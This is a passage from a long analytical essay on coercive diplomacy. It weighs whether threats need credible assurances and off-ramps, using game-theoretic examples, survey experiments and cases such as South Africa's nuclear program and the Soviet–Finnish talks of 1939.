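Tarar and Leventoğlu accept that audience costs exist but doubt that they work as Fearon hoped. Most earlier models treat the stake as something that only one side can have, whereas states can usually divide territory. Suppose two states dispute 100 square miles. The state that wants more land expects a war to be worth 50 square miles to it if it is resolved and 30 if it is unresolved, and the state in possession would give up at most 60 to avoid fighting. The resolved state would like to prove its resolve by publicly insisting on 50. But if that worked, an unresolved state would make the same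 demand and get 50 instead of 30. To make a demand that an unresolved state wouldn't copy, the resolved state has to insist on more than 60, and the other side would rather fight than give up that much. The demand clearly signals resolve but still leads to war.

They find that a moderate public commitment can prevent a war by giving the state that makes it more bargaining power, even if it doesn't reveal whether that state is resolved. Say the possessor thinks there is a 60% chance that its opponent is resolved, and that war would be worth 40 to it. An offer of 50 buys certain peace and leaves the possessor with 50. An offer of 30 leaves it with 70 if accepted, but only an unresolved opponent would accept. The lower offer is worth 52 on average, so the possessor risks war. Now suppose the opponent would publicly insist on at least 40 whether or not it is resolved. The possessor learns nothing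 from the commitment, but its low offer has to rise to 40. That offer is worth only 48 on average, so the possessor offers 50 instead.

This result comes from a model with two types of state, and the stakes of some disputes are hard to divide. Even so, it gives reason to doubt that firm public threats prevent wars by clearing up misunderstandings, because a threat strong enough to prove resolve may also leave no bargain that both sides prefer to war.

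### The argument against the adversary's exit

The arguments so far concern the threatener's own exit. Critics of off-ramps, including those who objected when Macron warned against humiliating Russia, want to close the adversary's exit too, which requires different arguments. They say that offering a way out reveals reluctance to punish, invites haggling, divides allies and lets aggressors escape with little penalty.

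Schelling gives some support to the worry about reluctance. He observed that proposing a bargain can make a party look eager for one, and that a concession can expose an earlier commitment as a fraud and make the adversary doubt the next one. Borghard (2021), in *Assumption #2*, likewise warns that a state can undermine its own credibility by trying to reassure its target.

The more often reluctant threateners offer a way out compared with firm ones, the more an offer suggests reluctance. Suppose a target thinks a threatener is equally likely to be firm or reluctant. If 80% of reluctant threateners would offer a way out and only 40% of firm ones would, an offer raises the target's estimate of the chance that the threatener is reluctant from a half to two-thirds. If firm threateners make such offers just as often, the estimate doesn't change. So this objection is weakest where threateners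 routinely announce the terms for ending a punishment, as with most sanctions, and strongest where a threatener suddenly improves its terms after the target has held out. Schelling suggests that a history of small successful bargains also helps, because it gives each side a visible reason to expect the other to meet it halfway.

Haggling is a danger when the target believes that a better offer is coming. In the equilibria of Dutta's 2023 model where bargaining drags on, both sides can open with extreme demands and soften them over time. In the autumn of 1939 Stalin moderated his territorial demands on Finland more than once, the Finns kept making counteroffers, and he eventually invaded. We can't know whether the Finns would have settled for his first terms if he had refused to discuss any others. Commitment theory supports the critics here, but only as a reason to commit to the terms of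 the exit, because a threatener that can convincingly refuse to improve an offer can make one without inviting haggling.

The point about allies comes from coalition politics rather than commitment theory. Members of a coalition usually want different things, and an offer to the adversary forces them to decide what they would settle for. The adversary can widen any disagreement by accepting only part of the offer, as the Bush administration feared Iraq would do over Kuwait. But refusing every exit can also split a coalition if some members joined only to reverse an invasion and do not want to fight for anything more. Which danger is greater depends on the coalition, and allies can reduce both by agreeing privately on their minimum terms.

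The most serious objection is that soft landings encourage aggression. A government thinking of seizing a neighbour's province might have a 0.3 chance of gaining 50, for an expected gain of 15. If it would lose 30 by failing, the 0.7 chance of failure means an expected loss of 21, and it does not invade. But if it expects other governments to arrange a soft landing that halves the loss from failure, its expected loss falls to 10.5, and the invasion looks worthwhile.

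| What the aggressor expects | Chance of success | Expected gain | Cost of failure | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No soft landing | 0.3 | 15 | 30 | 21 | Deterred |
| Soft landing that halves the cost | 0.3 | 15 | 15 | 10.5 | Attacks |
| Soft landing that saves 5 | 0.3 | 15 | 25 | 17.5 | Deterred |
| Soft landing that halves the cost, but a better-defended neighbour | 0.2 | 10 | 15 | 12 | Deterred |

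The arithmetic is sound, and it would hold even if the aggressor had no doubt about the victim's resolve. The result is therefore about what an aggressor loses if it fails, not about commitment. An exit reduces that loss and so might encourage aggression, just as a lenient bankruptcy law might encourage reckless borrowing.

However, much depends on how far an exit reduces the loss from failure. In this example, that loss has to drop below about 21.4 before attacking becomes worthwhile, so other governments could reduce it by more than a quarter and still deter the attack. Much of the loss from a failed invasion, such as dead soldiers and destroyed tanks, is also permanent whatever the settlement. Promising to lift sanctions after a full withdrawal reduces the loss less than letting the invader keep some of the land, in which case the invasion may hardly have failed.

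A soft landing also weakens deterrence only if the aggressor expects it before attacking. If the aggressor sees only an even chance of one, its average loss from failure is 22.5 and its expected loss is 15.75, which is still just enough to deter it. An exit that other governments first offer during a war can't have encouraged that war, but it can lead the next aggressor to expect one. The critics are therefore asking governments to accept a longer or riskier war now to discourage a later one. Sometimes that will be the right decision, but a losing leader with no soft landing has more reason to gamble on fighting.

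Commitment matters here because a government that wants the deterrent effect has to say beforehand that it will refuse an easy way out, and then keep its word when refusing has become damaging. It could bind itself with public promises, as leaders do in Fearon's account, as long as it promises to punish the invader only if the invader stays.

The need for that condition is easy to miss in the game of chicken. A driver who swerves is safe because the other car goes past him, so the driver without a steering wheel doesn't have to promise anything. A government with bombers or sanctions does, because it could still use them on a target that complied. Schelling therefore distinguishes committing to an act from committing to a response that depends on what the other side does, and says that a deterrent threat requires the second. In one of the games in his 1956 essay, the threat is useless by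 itself because the other player knows the threatener would gain by exploiting compliance. The threatener has to commit both to punishing defiance, even though punishing would hurt the threatener too, and to leaving a compliant opponent alone.

Schelling even recommends helping an opponent to give way. If the opponent is ready to make a moderate concession, Schelling suggests showing him that it is consistent with his earlier position, and accepting a less impressive victory in order to get the concession at all. This does not weaken the commitment to punish the opponent if he refuses.

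## The view that a threat needs a way out, and why firmness can undercut it

Schelling held that a threat gives its target no choice unless the threatener will leave the target alone if it complies, but he wrote far more about making the threat believable than about making this implied promise believable. Pauly thinks the Cold War explains the imbalance. Western strategists had to persuade Moscow that the United States would risk nuclear war for its allies, and Schelling said that "The Art of Commitment" was about "the threats that are hard to make." The strategists also mostly studied deterrence, in which the promise is easier to believe.

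Pauly's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) added a third position to the debate over leaving an adversary a way out. It describes an assurance dilemma, in which a coercer's firmness can close the target's way out even when the coercer means to keep it open.

### How often threats work

Threats by powerful countries fail surprisingly often. Pauly cites three counts in which American threats succeeded 18, 29 and 31 percent of the time, and a fourth in which coercers with the larger military budget got what they demanded in 36 percent of cases. Some of the samples are tiny. The 29 percent figure comes from George and Simons's seven cases, so one more success would have raised it to 43 percent.

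These rates don't show that missing assurances are to blame, because a threat can also fail when the target thinks it is a bluff, can bear the punishment or finds the demand too large. The counts also leave out targets that gave way before anyone threatened them. And a policy can succeed even when the threat fails, as Sechser points out in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*. The United States couldn't get Saddam Hussein to leave Kuwait by threatening him, but it drove his army out after six weeks of fighting.

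Attempts to stop nuclear weapons programs seem to have gone better. Pauly counts 21 attempts and finds that 15, or 71 percent, won some concession. But he includes concessions that didn't last, such as South Africa's cancellation of a nuclear test in 1977. South Africa went on to build six bombs. The figure would be weak evidence for the assurance dilemma, and Pauly doesn't use it that way.

Ransomware better isolates the role of the promise, because nobody doubts the threat once the files are locked. In May 2017, hackers linked to North Korea used the WannaCry virus to encrypt files on 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 to restore them. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the last chapter of Pauly's book, only about 300 victims had paid after a week, or just over one in a thousand. Victims suspected that paying wouldn't get their files back, and the hackers made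 little effort to restore them. Some victims may have had backup copies, so mistrust may not explain every refusal.

### Why a coercer might punish a target that has complied

Carrying out a threat usually hurts the coercer too, so a coercer that wanted only compliance has no reason to carry it out once the target complies. In many models of bargaining, the target can therefore be sure that it will be spared if it complies. Pauly thinks this assumption is a mistake, because the coercer may be lying, have other demands, lack control over everyone on its own side, or change its mind.

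A lying coercer wants to inflict the punishment even if the target complies. Japan kept its diplomats talking in Washington in 1941 after it had decided on war. A coercer may also want to impress others who are watching. When Cambodia seized the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, Henry Kissinger argued for air strikes even after the United States had secured the crew's release, because "it is we who define the hazards." Pauly has no separate remedy for lying, but he thinks the remedies for the other three problems also suggest sincerity, since a coercer set on punishment has little reason to take the political trouble of adopting them.

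A coercer may intend to keep its promise but have allies who want more than it does. In 1757 a British garrison of 2,300 surrendered Fort William Henry to the French general Montcalm, who agreed to let it retreat. France's Native allies had canoed hundreds of miles for no pay except plunder. They felt the terms cheated them of it and attacked the British columns as they left, causing dozens of casualties. Pauly calls such actors spoilers. Coalition members that want less than the main coercer don't undermine its promise, because they will accept any deal it accepts. The coercer can buy off spoilers, bring them into the agreement or keep them out of the talks. This can be hard when it recruited the same allies to make its threat more frightening.

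The coercer may also change its mind because of what the target concedes. A government that admits to a secret weapons program may alarm the coercer into demanding more. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist, calls this the cheater's dilemma. A criminal suspect has the same problem, and a shrewd one admits only what the police can already prove. Pauly suggests that the coercer show the target what it knows, as the United States and Britain did with Libya in 2003, so that a confession reveals nothing new. The target can then also see what the coercer has missed.

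Finally, a coercer may use one punishment to back several demands. Suppose sanctions do 100 units of harm to a country, and the coercer wants it to give up a weapons program it values at 30 and to carry out political reforms that would harm its rulers by 90. If the sanctions stay until the country does both, giving up only the weapons brings no relief, and doing both means losing 120 to avoid losing 100, so it does neither. If the coercer instead ties 40 of the 100 to the weapons and lifts that part once the program is gone, the country can give up 30 to avoid losing 40. Pauly calls this disentangling demands.

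### South Africa's bomb and apartheid

From the mid-1970s, South Africa's white-minority government faced demands to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would have opened all its nuclear sites to inspectors, and to end apartheid, its system of racial segregation. In the summer of 1977, Soviet satellites photographed what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari Desert, and the Soviet government told the United States.

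The American ambassador warned that a nuclear test would have the most serious consequences for relations between the two countries. Pik Botha, the South African foreign minister, denied everything and demanded proof. Cyrus Vance, the American secretary of state, gave the coordinates of a drilling rig and offered photographs. President Carter wrote on a memo about the crisis, "If they have to lie about what their plans were, let them do so." South Africa called off the test and pledged that it did not intend to develop nuclear explosives. The shared evidence and the chance to save face apparently stopped the test, but South Africa's leaders had no intention of keeping the pledge, and the program continued in secret.

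South Africa's leaders expected sanctions whatever they did about the treaty. At the end of August, their embassy in Washington reported that American policy toward white-ruled southern Africa had gained momentum and would be hard to slow. Andre Buys, who later chaired a group on nuclear strategy at the state arms company, recalled the reasoning: "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty." By the end of 1979, South Africa had its first nuclear device.

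President Reagan tried to separate the two demands. In 1981 he let Botha know that he wasn't insisting on majority rule. But in 1986 Congress overrode his veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which put the nuclear and apartheid demands into one law. When Botha showed some interest in the NPT that year, an American envoy told him that relief from the broader sanctions would depend on political reform. The sanctions were hurting by then, but a review of the nuclear program in September 1985 had kept the existing plan for seven bombs.

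The deadlock ended after F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and gave in on both issues. He ordered the bombs dismantled, released Nelson Mandela and opened the way to talks on a democratic constitution. South Africa completed its accession to the NPT on 10 July 1991, and President George H. W. Bush lifted the Act's sanctions the same day. Even then, South African officials worried that admitting to the arsenal would bring the rough treatment Iraq was getting. They acknowledged enriching uranium to weapons grade but did not disclose the bombs until March 1993.

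It is hard to know how much of this story assurance explains. The embassy's report dates from the crisis itself, but much of the other testimony comes from officials who had an interest in blaming foreign hostility for their decision to build the bomb. South Africa also had security reasons to want one, with Cuban troops and Soviet weapons in Angola. The 1981 meeting fits Pauly's account poorly. Reagan had just dropped the demand for majority rule, yet Botha still refused to sign the treaty because he thought uncertainty about whether South Africa had the bomb was a useful deterrent. Reagan then eased the nuclear demand too, so nobody found out whether punishment over the nuclear program alone would have worked. Pauly himself attributes the final disarmament mainly to the end of apartheid, because white leaders did not want to hand nuclear weapons to a Black-majority government.

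Separating the demands would also have relaxed some of the pressure over apartheid in return for a signature on a different subject. Tied demands can achieve more than separate ones if the total pressure is great enough. In the earlier example, suppose the rulers would lose only 65 from the reforms. If the demands are tied, the country does both, accepting a loss of 95 to avoid a loss of 100. If they are separated, it gives up the weapons but keeps its political system, because it loses only 60 from the remaining sanctions. De Klerk's choice looks a little like the tied version, since he knew that neither concession alone would end the sanctions, and he made both.

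### A threat that loses its force on compliance

Pauly uses a stick to illustrate the coercer's predicament. Throwing the stick away, breaking it or locking it up would make a promise not to use it more believable, but the target might then stop fearing it. Ideally, the stick would stay intact as long as the target defied the coercer and fall apart once the target complied.

The threat in the game of chicken works like this, but few threats between governments do. An army massed on a border to enforce a demand can still invade after the target accepts, and invading may be easier if the target has given up its defences.

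A government can specify in advance what will end some punishments. The 1986 Act listed five conditions for lifting its sanctions, including the release of all political prisoners and the repeal of two of the main apartheid laws. When De Klerk complained in September 1990 that the sanctions were still in place, Bush could tell him which conditions South Africa had not fully met, and by June 1991 it had met them all. The law made a nuclear concession worth little by itself, but it also made the reward for full compliance unusually clear. However, written conditions bind a coercer only until its legislature changes them, and they may tempt a target to satisfy only their wording.

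A punishment can lose its effect if it continues after the offence stops. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* cites Andrew Miller's research on the International Criminal Court, which found that attacks on civilians drop when the court indicts people linked to an armed group, but return to their earlier level if the court doesn't lift the indictments. However, a court has reasons not to trade away an indictment, since its job is to try people for what they have already done.

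### When a coercer needs to promise restraint

Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, use a formal model of two states in a crisis. A state can try to convince its adversary that it will fight if challenged (a threat) and that it won't attack otherwise (an assurance). They find that threats are useful in a wide range of disputes. There are usually several settlements that both sides prefer to war, and a threat gets the threatener a better one by raising the least it will accept. An assurance lowers that minimum, so a state has reason to give one only when it would otherwise face a war.

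An invented example shows how that can happen. Two states share an island. The present border is worth 20 to State A. Launching a surprise attack on State B would be worth 30 to A, and suffering one would leave A with 10. B can work this out and would rather strike first than wait, so A can expect to end up with 10. Now suppose A's leader publicly promises not to attack and would lose 15 at home by breaking the promise. Attacking is now worth only 15, so A prefers the present border. B no longer needs to strike first, and A keeps its 20.

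Often A would not need to promise anything. If B could give A a strip of land worth a little more than 10, A would have no reason to attack and would do better to use threats to get a wider strip. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, this kind of bargain fails when the states place too little value on compromises or when power is shifting. In the first case, for example, A may want a holy city in the middle of the island and care nothing for the fields around it. In the second, the strip may contain the forts that protect the rest of B's land. Handing it over would make A's next attack easier, so B may prefer to fight now unless it trusts A to stop.

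Kydd and McManus apply their model to Cold War Europe and to the Sudetenland crisis of 1938, in which Czechoslovakia gave up its border fortifications to Germany along with the territory. They also discuss false assurances like Hitler's. A state that plans to attack later can have just as much reason to promise restraint as one that doesn't.

Partly for this reason, Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that peaceful intentions are systematically harder to signal than resolve. A hostile state that is growing stronger has reason to behave peacefully until it is strong enough not to, so its good behaviour proves little. But a rising state that isn't willing to fight over a dispute has reason to back down while it is still weak, so one that stands firm is probably willing to fight. Signals of peaceful intent can also harm honest senders. A peaceful country that shrinks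 its army to reassure one neighbour becomes more vulnerable to the others, whereas a leader who really will fight loses nothing by staking his reputation on a threat. And a gesture of goodwill may concern something the sender never cared about, while a state making demands wants the other side to know what it cares about most.

If Yoder is right, the promise in the island example may not restrain A's leader, because voters who dislike weakness may not mind much if he breaks a promise to hold back. Yoder cites experiments in which audience costs were smaller for broken assurances than for broken threats, and others in which broken assurances produced none. If A's leader lost only 5 by breaking his word, attacking would still be worth 25 to him, and B would still have reason to strike first.

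Pauly says coercion always needs some assurance, while Kydd and McManus say it only sometimes does. They disagree partly because they define assurance differently. Kydd and McManus model it as a step a leader chooses to take, whereas Pauly includes anything the target can infer. He finds about thirteen times as many threats as assurances in American National Security Strategy documents, and reports that Kydd and McManus found nearly twenty times as many in presidents' statements about the Soviet Union from 1950 to 1989. Pauly sees such figures as evidence of a bias toward threats. But if Kydd and McManus are right, presidents may talk less about restraint because they need to less often. The counts can't settle this because they miss assurances that go unstated because everyone takes them for granted.

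Another disagreement is whether a coercer behaves like a single person. A consistent decision-maker that finds punishing others burdensome will stop punishing once it has what it wants, and its target can rely on that without a special promise. Reagan could not have given South Africa the same assurance, because Congress could impose sanctions he opposed.

### Why strength can be a handicap

Sechser explains why militarily stronger coercers may not succeed more often, even though their power makes their threats more believable. In the model, the target need not distrust the coercer. The coercer makes a demand, and the target accepts or refuses. If it refuses, they fight a costly war and the winner takes everything. The coercer doesn't know how resolved the target is, so a larger demand gains more if the target accepts but raises the risk of war.

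In an invented example, the stake is worth 100 to each side, and each has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting would do harm worth 10 to a resolved target and 40 to an unresolved one, so the resolved target would give up as much as 60 to avoid war and the unresolved one as much as 90. To keep the example simple, the stronger coercer's only advantage is that war harms it less.

| Coercer's cost of fighting | Chance that the target is resolved | Average result of demanding 60 | Average result of demanding 90 | Better demand | Risk of war |
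|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 60 | 55 | 60 | None |
| 5 | 50% | 60 | 67.5 | 90 | 50% |
| 5 | 80% | 60 | 54 | 60 | None |

The stronger coercer can tolerate a refusal, so it asks for more and fails half the time. The last row shows Sechser's other surprising result, that threats are more likely to succeed when the coercer believes the target is resolved, because the coercer then asks for less. So a strong state's low success rate may be partly due to its ambitious demands. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage* accepts that demands can be too large, and finds some support for that explanation in the nuclear cases.

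In the Finnish talks of 1939, Sechser's main example, Stalin's negotiators tried to find out what the Finns would accept, at one point asking over a map, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw the purpose of the question and would not cooperate. Stalin believed they would not dare stand up to Soviet power, so he kept his demands high. The war that followed killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, though Finland ceded more land than he had first demanded.

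In an earlier work that Pauly discusses, Sechser gives another reason for weak states to resist strong ones. Giving in can earn a country a reputation as an easy target, and a strong neighbour can return with a new demand. He proposes that the strong state add a side payment. Pauly fairly objects that side payments leave the target's suspicion in place, but a large enough payment can make the risk worth taking, at least for a target that fears future demands more than immediate punishment.

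Max Abrahms's *The Credibility Paradox* (2013) describes a similar problem for terrorist groups. Killing civilians shows that a group will carry out its threats, but it can also convince the public that the group wants to destroy them whatever they concede. Pauly cites Abrahms among the writers who blame the failure of terrorist violence on assurances that aren't credible. Governments have other reasons to refuse terrorists, such as not wanting to encourage more terrorism, so a low success rate alone can't show that Abrahms is right. His mechanism also differs from Sechser's because the public judges the group's aims by its cruelty, and a weak group can be as cruel as a strong one.

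### Whether firmness has to weaken the promise

Pauly sometimes writes as if making a threat more believable always makes the promise not to punish compliance less believable. This is plausible for military power, since a state strong enough to punish defiance is usually strong enough to punish compliance too. If all firmness worked this way, a coercer could only look for a threat strong enough to frighten the target but not so strong that the target stopped believing the promise.

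But Pauly rejects that advice, which he calls the "Goldilocks principle," and objects that several other writers, including Sechser, Kydd and McManus, and Cebul and colleagues, assume a steady trade-off. He thinks some of the damage comes suddenly, when a coercer loses control over whether to punish. For example, a president who threatens sanctions can still call them off, but may lose that power once a legislature writes them into law. On Taiwan, Pauly says the United States can give China better assurances without weakening its threats. The word "dilemma" seems a little strong, because much depends on how a coercer shows firmness.

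| Way of showing firmness | Effect on the promise to stop | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Building up military strength | Makes it easier to punish a target that has complied | A record of restraint, or a side payment |
| Recruiting allies or a legislature | Adds others who can punish on their own | Settle beforehand who can lift the punishment |
| Attaching more demands to the same sanctions | Makes a single concession worthless | Give each demand its own punishment |
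| Publicly threatening to punish defiance | Does little harm if the threat covers only defiance | State the terms of relief just as publicly |

Military strength is the hardest problem to fix, because a state can't give up its army for the length of a crisis, and a record of restraint takes years to build. The other fixes may also make the coercer less firm. If it leaves a hard-line ally out of the talks, it may lose that ally's help with sanctions, and if it lifts part of a punishment, it has less left to enforce its remaining demands. When the dispute is over something hidden, sharing evidence probably weakens the coercer's position least, because a target that learns how much the coercer knows has less hope of denying the charge and less to fear from admitting it.

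## Whether offering a way out makes threats less believed

Critics and defenders of off-ramps disagree about how much an offer lowers p, the target's estimate of the chance that it will be punished if it defies the threat. That depends on how people interpret one another's intentions, which researchers have studied using surveys and records of past crises.

### A survey about the Senkaku Islands

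In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to imagine advising their government in a crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demands that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader says he looks forward to peaceful relations but threatens "active measures" if the United States refuses. American experts explain that he means provocations against US forces in the East China Sea, to pressure them into leaving the region.

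The researchers randomly varied two facts. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others read that China did. Everyone read that China had settled a similar dispute with Vietnam in 2020 by agreeing to divide the Paracel Islands. In one version China had respected the deal since, and in the other it had pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then rated, on five-point scales, how likely China was to challenge the American military presence if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so later even if the United States gave in. The first rating measures threat credibility, and the second measures assurance credibility, scored so that a higher number means more trust in China. Respondents also chose one of four responses to the demand: accept it, refuse but ask Japan to concede if any conflict broke out, refuse but ask Japan to concede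 only once more than 100 Americans had died, or reject it at all costs.

The table shows the average effects, in points on those scales.

| Change in the scenario | Threat credibility | Assurance credibility | Willingness to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| China has military superiority | +0.40 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| China kept its deal with Vietnam | No detectable change | +0.34 | −0.29 |

Chinese power made the threat more believable and the promise less believable, as the assurance dilemma predicts, but the first effect was about twice as large as the second. China's record of restraint made the promise more believable and barely changed how believable the threat was. In a simulation that holds everything else at its average, this record made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Adjusting for age, party, education and similar traits changes these figures only slightly.

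The estimated effect of restraint on the threat's credibility is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.13 points to a rise of about the same size, so a small change is still possible. Even a fall of 0.13 points would be much smaller than the gain in trust.

Military superiority widened the gap between the two chances of punishment by about 0.22 points (0.40 minus 0.18), and restraint widened it by about 0.34. Restraint also reduced resistance more, by nearly the same ratio. The scales are rough, so the close match is probably partly luck, but it suggests that ordinary people weigh both beliefs when they think about giving in.

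Cebul and colleagues had expected restraint to help without harming the threat. They reason that a state with a good record has a motive to keep its word, since breaking it would stiffen resistance to its later demands. The record also suggests that the state never wanted more than it asked for. Their example is Bismarck, who annexed no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then tied Germany to its neighbours by treaty, which for a time calmed their fear of German power. A state can show this restraint and still punish defiance, because a reputation for carrying out threats is separate from a reputation for keeping agreements.

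Cebul and colleagues also think that powerful states most need a record of restraint, because their power makes their promises doubtful. The survey doesn't clearly support that idea, since restraint helped China by about as much whether it was the stronger or the weaker side. The survey also didn't show power doing more harm than good. The median respondent thought China "as likely as not" to carry out its threat, so extra power could still make the threat much more believable. Cebul and colleagues suggest that a state whose threats everyone already believes would gain less from more power and could still lose trust. They have the United States in mind, but an experiment on Americans facing China can't test how people respond to American threats.

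The researchers used mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits an effect into the parts that run through different beliefs, to check why restraint reduced resistance. Some of the effect ran through beliefs about whether the assurance was credible. However, the method assumes that nothing unmeasured drives both the belief and the choice, which may not be true here. Hawkish instincts, for example, could lead a person both to distrust China and to want to resist it.

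The respondents were also members of the public with nothing at stake. Cebul and colleagues reply that officials are better at thinking several moves ahead, so they should care even more about what happens after they comply. The respondents who most resembled officials gave similar answers. This is a reasonable defence of the direction of the effects, but it is little evidence of their size.

The survey's main limitation as evidence about off-ramps is that nobody in it offers one. China's leader gives the same assurance in every version, so the results can't show how an assurance affects a threat. An offer made midway through a crisis might reveal that China's resolve is weakening, but a five-year-old deal with Vietnam can't, so the results are compatible with the view that off-ramps weaken threats. It is also unclear how much of the 0.34 comes from keeping a bargain and how much from breaking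 one, because every version mentioned China's later conduct toward Vietnam.

A closer test would hold China's record constant and vary what its leader says after the United States has refused. In one version, he would only repeat the demand. In the others, he would add a promise to leave American forces alone once China has the islands, propose a joint announcement that lets Washington claim the idea as its own, or offer to settle for half of the islands. If the critics are right, belief in the threat should be lower after any of these offers than after the repeated demand. I suspect the offers would not all reduce belief equally, so they are worth comparing.

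Real targets don't always treat a bad record as decisive. Libya dismantled its nuclear program after 2003 with American assurances that Washington would not press for regime change, and in 2011 the United States intervened against its government. Iran nevertheless accepted limits on its own program in 2015. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, Pauly concludes that other kinds of assurance can make up for a poor reputation. Sechser, though, has found across many countries that targets resist more often when the state making demands is nearby, has attacked them before or can project power over long distances. Fear of further demands would explain this pattern, but Sechser acknowledges that his data can't prove that it does.

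### Whether voters hold leaders to a promise of restraint

A leader without a good record could promise restraint in public, but this works only if voters punish leaders for breaking that promise as they do for making empty threats.

*Backing Out or Backing In* (Levy, McKoy and colleagues, 2015) tested this on 2,226 Americans recruited online in summer 2014. In its scenario, one country invades another, and the president either threatens to send troops if the attack continues or says the United States will stay out. The attack continues, and the president either keeps his word or breaks it.

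| What the president said | What he did | Respondents who approved |
|---|---|---|
| The US will stay out | Stayed out | 51% |
| The US will send troops | Stayed out | 29% |
| The US will send troops | Sent troops | 53% |
| The US will stay out | Sent troops | 41% |

Approval of the president was 22 points lower when he dropped a threat and 12 points lower when he broke a promise to stay out. Other respondents read that he had changed course because of new information and that military experts agreed with him. With that excuse, 51% approved of the broken promise, statistically indistinguishable from the 53% who approved when he had threatened force and used it. The excuse helped even more when he dropped a threat, with 65% approving, 14 points more than when he stayed out all along.

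This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make an assurance binding by announcing it. A coercer that learns something alarming from a target's confession, as in the cheater's dilemma, could cite that new information as its reason for breaking the assurance, and voters accept that excuse. When the scenario gave no reason for the president's change of mind, respondents were 8 points more likely to assume he had new information if he had gone to war than if he had backed away from one.

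The penalty for a broken promise may also be smaller than 12 points, or zero. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs* (2022), a preprint reporting a 2021 repeat of the experiment, again found a penalty for dropping a threat but none for breaking a promise to stay out. Both results fit Yoder's claim that peaceful intentions are harder to signal than resolve.

Still, the promise in these surveys differs from coercive assurance because the president asks nothing of the invader in return for staying out, and the invader carries on attacking. Voters might be much angrier with a president who bombed a country after it had done what he demanded. Levy and colleagues also suspect that many respondents took "we will stay out" to mean "we will stay out for now". A president who stated exactly what the target had to do, and what would follow, would find it harder to claim that his promise was only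 temporary.

### Firmness and flexibility in past crises

Surveys can isolate one fact at a time, but they use imaginary crises. Huth's *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War* (1988) examines 58 real ones. In each, one state threatened to attack another, and a third state, the defender, threatened to fight on the victim's behalf. Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 of the 58 (59%) as successes for the defender.

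Defenders did better when they could deny the attacker a quick victory on the battlefield. Huth found that reciprocity also contributed strongly to their success, meaning that they answered the attacker's diplomatic and military moves in kind instead of always escalating or always giving ground. Russell Leng also favoured reciprocity over bullying in his earlier research comparing bargaining strategies.

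Huth found that deterrence failed more often when the defender had previously backed down under pressure from the same attacker, as critics of off-ramps would expect. But it also failed more often when the defender had been intransigent in past confrontations with that attacker. If attackers simply took flexibility as a sign of weakness, intransigence should have made deterrence more likely to succeed.

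Danilovic and Clare (2021), in *Flexibility and Firmness in Crisis Bargaining*, studied how the main parties bargained in a wider set of international crises, from 1918 to 2015. When both sides mixed firmness with flexibility, crises tended to end peacefully without one side making all the concessions. The mixture did not have to follow a fixed rule such as tit-for-tat. War was most likely when both sides were rigidly firm.

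Part of this is close to true by definition, since two governments that never soften their demands can't compromise. Danilovic and Clare's more informative finding is that a state that relied on threats alone gained no substantial advantage, even when its opponent did not do the same. That counts against the idea that the firmer party usually wins. However, the best outcomes in their study came when both sides were flexible, and a government can't control whether its opponent is.

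### Why the crisis records can mislead

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein read Huth and Russett's 58 cases very differently. They accepted only 10 as genuine attempts at deterrence, and at most two of those as successes. They blamed the failures on psychological biases that lead determined challengers to ignore warnings. The disagreement seemed to be about how much evidence a historian needs to conclude that one state really intended to attack or that another really intended to defend.

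Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, thinks the cause is how crises start. Before challenging anyone, a state considers whether the defender is likely to fight. If the defender looks weak, an opportunist may challenge it and withdraw on finding that it is willing to fight. If the defender looks strong, opportunists don't challenge it, and only a state that wants the prize badly enough to risk war will start a crisis. Among crises that happen, the most believable threats therefore tend to meet the most determined opponents, and they fail more often. By excluding the crises in which threats were less believable, Lebow and Stein excluded many of the successes. The states that a strong threat deterred from the start don't appear in the list of crises.

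For example, Huth and Russett had found in earlier work that deterrence was more likely to fail when the defender had a military alliance with the state it was protecting. A likelier explanation than alliances inviting attack is that an attacker who challenges a state with a committed ally has already accepted the risk of fighting both.

Signorino and Tarar (2006), in *A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence*, got the same result about alliances when they reanalysed Huth's data, and they suspect the same cause. Their model, in which the attacker anticipates the defender's response, overturned many of Huth's conclusions. For instance, they found that nuclear weapons, foreign trade and the long-term balance of forces do affect whether deterrence succeeds. This doesn't refute Huth's finding about reciprocity, but conclusions from these crises evidently depend a good deal on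 the statistical model.

Off-ramps also have a selection problem, because leaders choose when to offer them. Suppose that of 100 aggressors, 50 are opportunists, 80% of whom will back down, and 50 are determined, 20% of whom will back down. Suppose also that offering a way out doesn't change either rate. Defenders can partly tell the two kinds apart, and they mostly make offers to opponents who seem ready to settle.

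| | Opportunists | Determined aggressors | Number that back down | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender offers a way out | 40 | 10 | 34 | 68% |
| Defender offers none | 10 | 40 | 16 | 32% |

Offers appear to double the success rate even though they have no effect. If defenders instead made most of their offers to the opponents they feared most, the success rates with and without offers would swap, and the offers would look harmful.

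Researchers can control for what they can measure, such as the military balance, but not for what leaders privately noticed about each other. A president may become flexible because he has learned through a back channel that the other side wants to settle. Many of Danilovic and Clare's peaceful crises could have followed this pattern. I think the statistics as a whole make it hard to believe that conciliatory steps regularly wreck a threat, because selection would have to hide a lot of damage, but they don't show how much good such steps do.

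### Whether a guaranteed exit invites the offence

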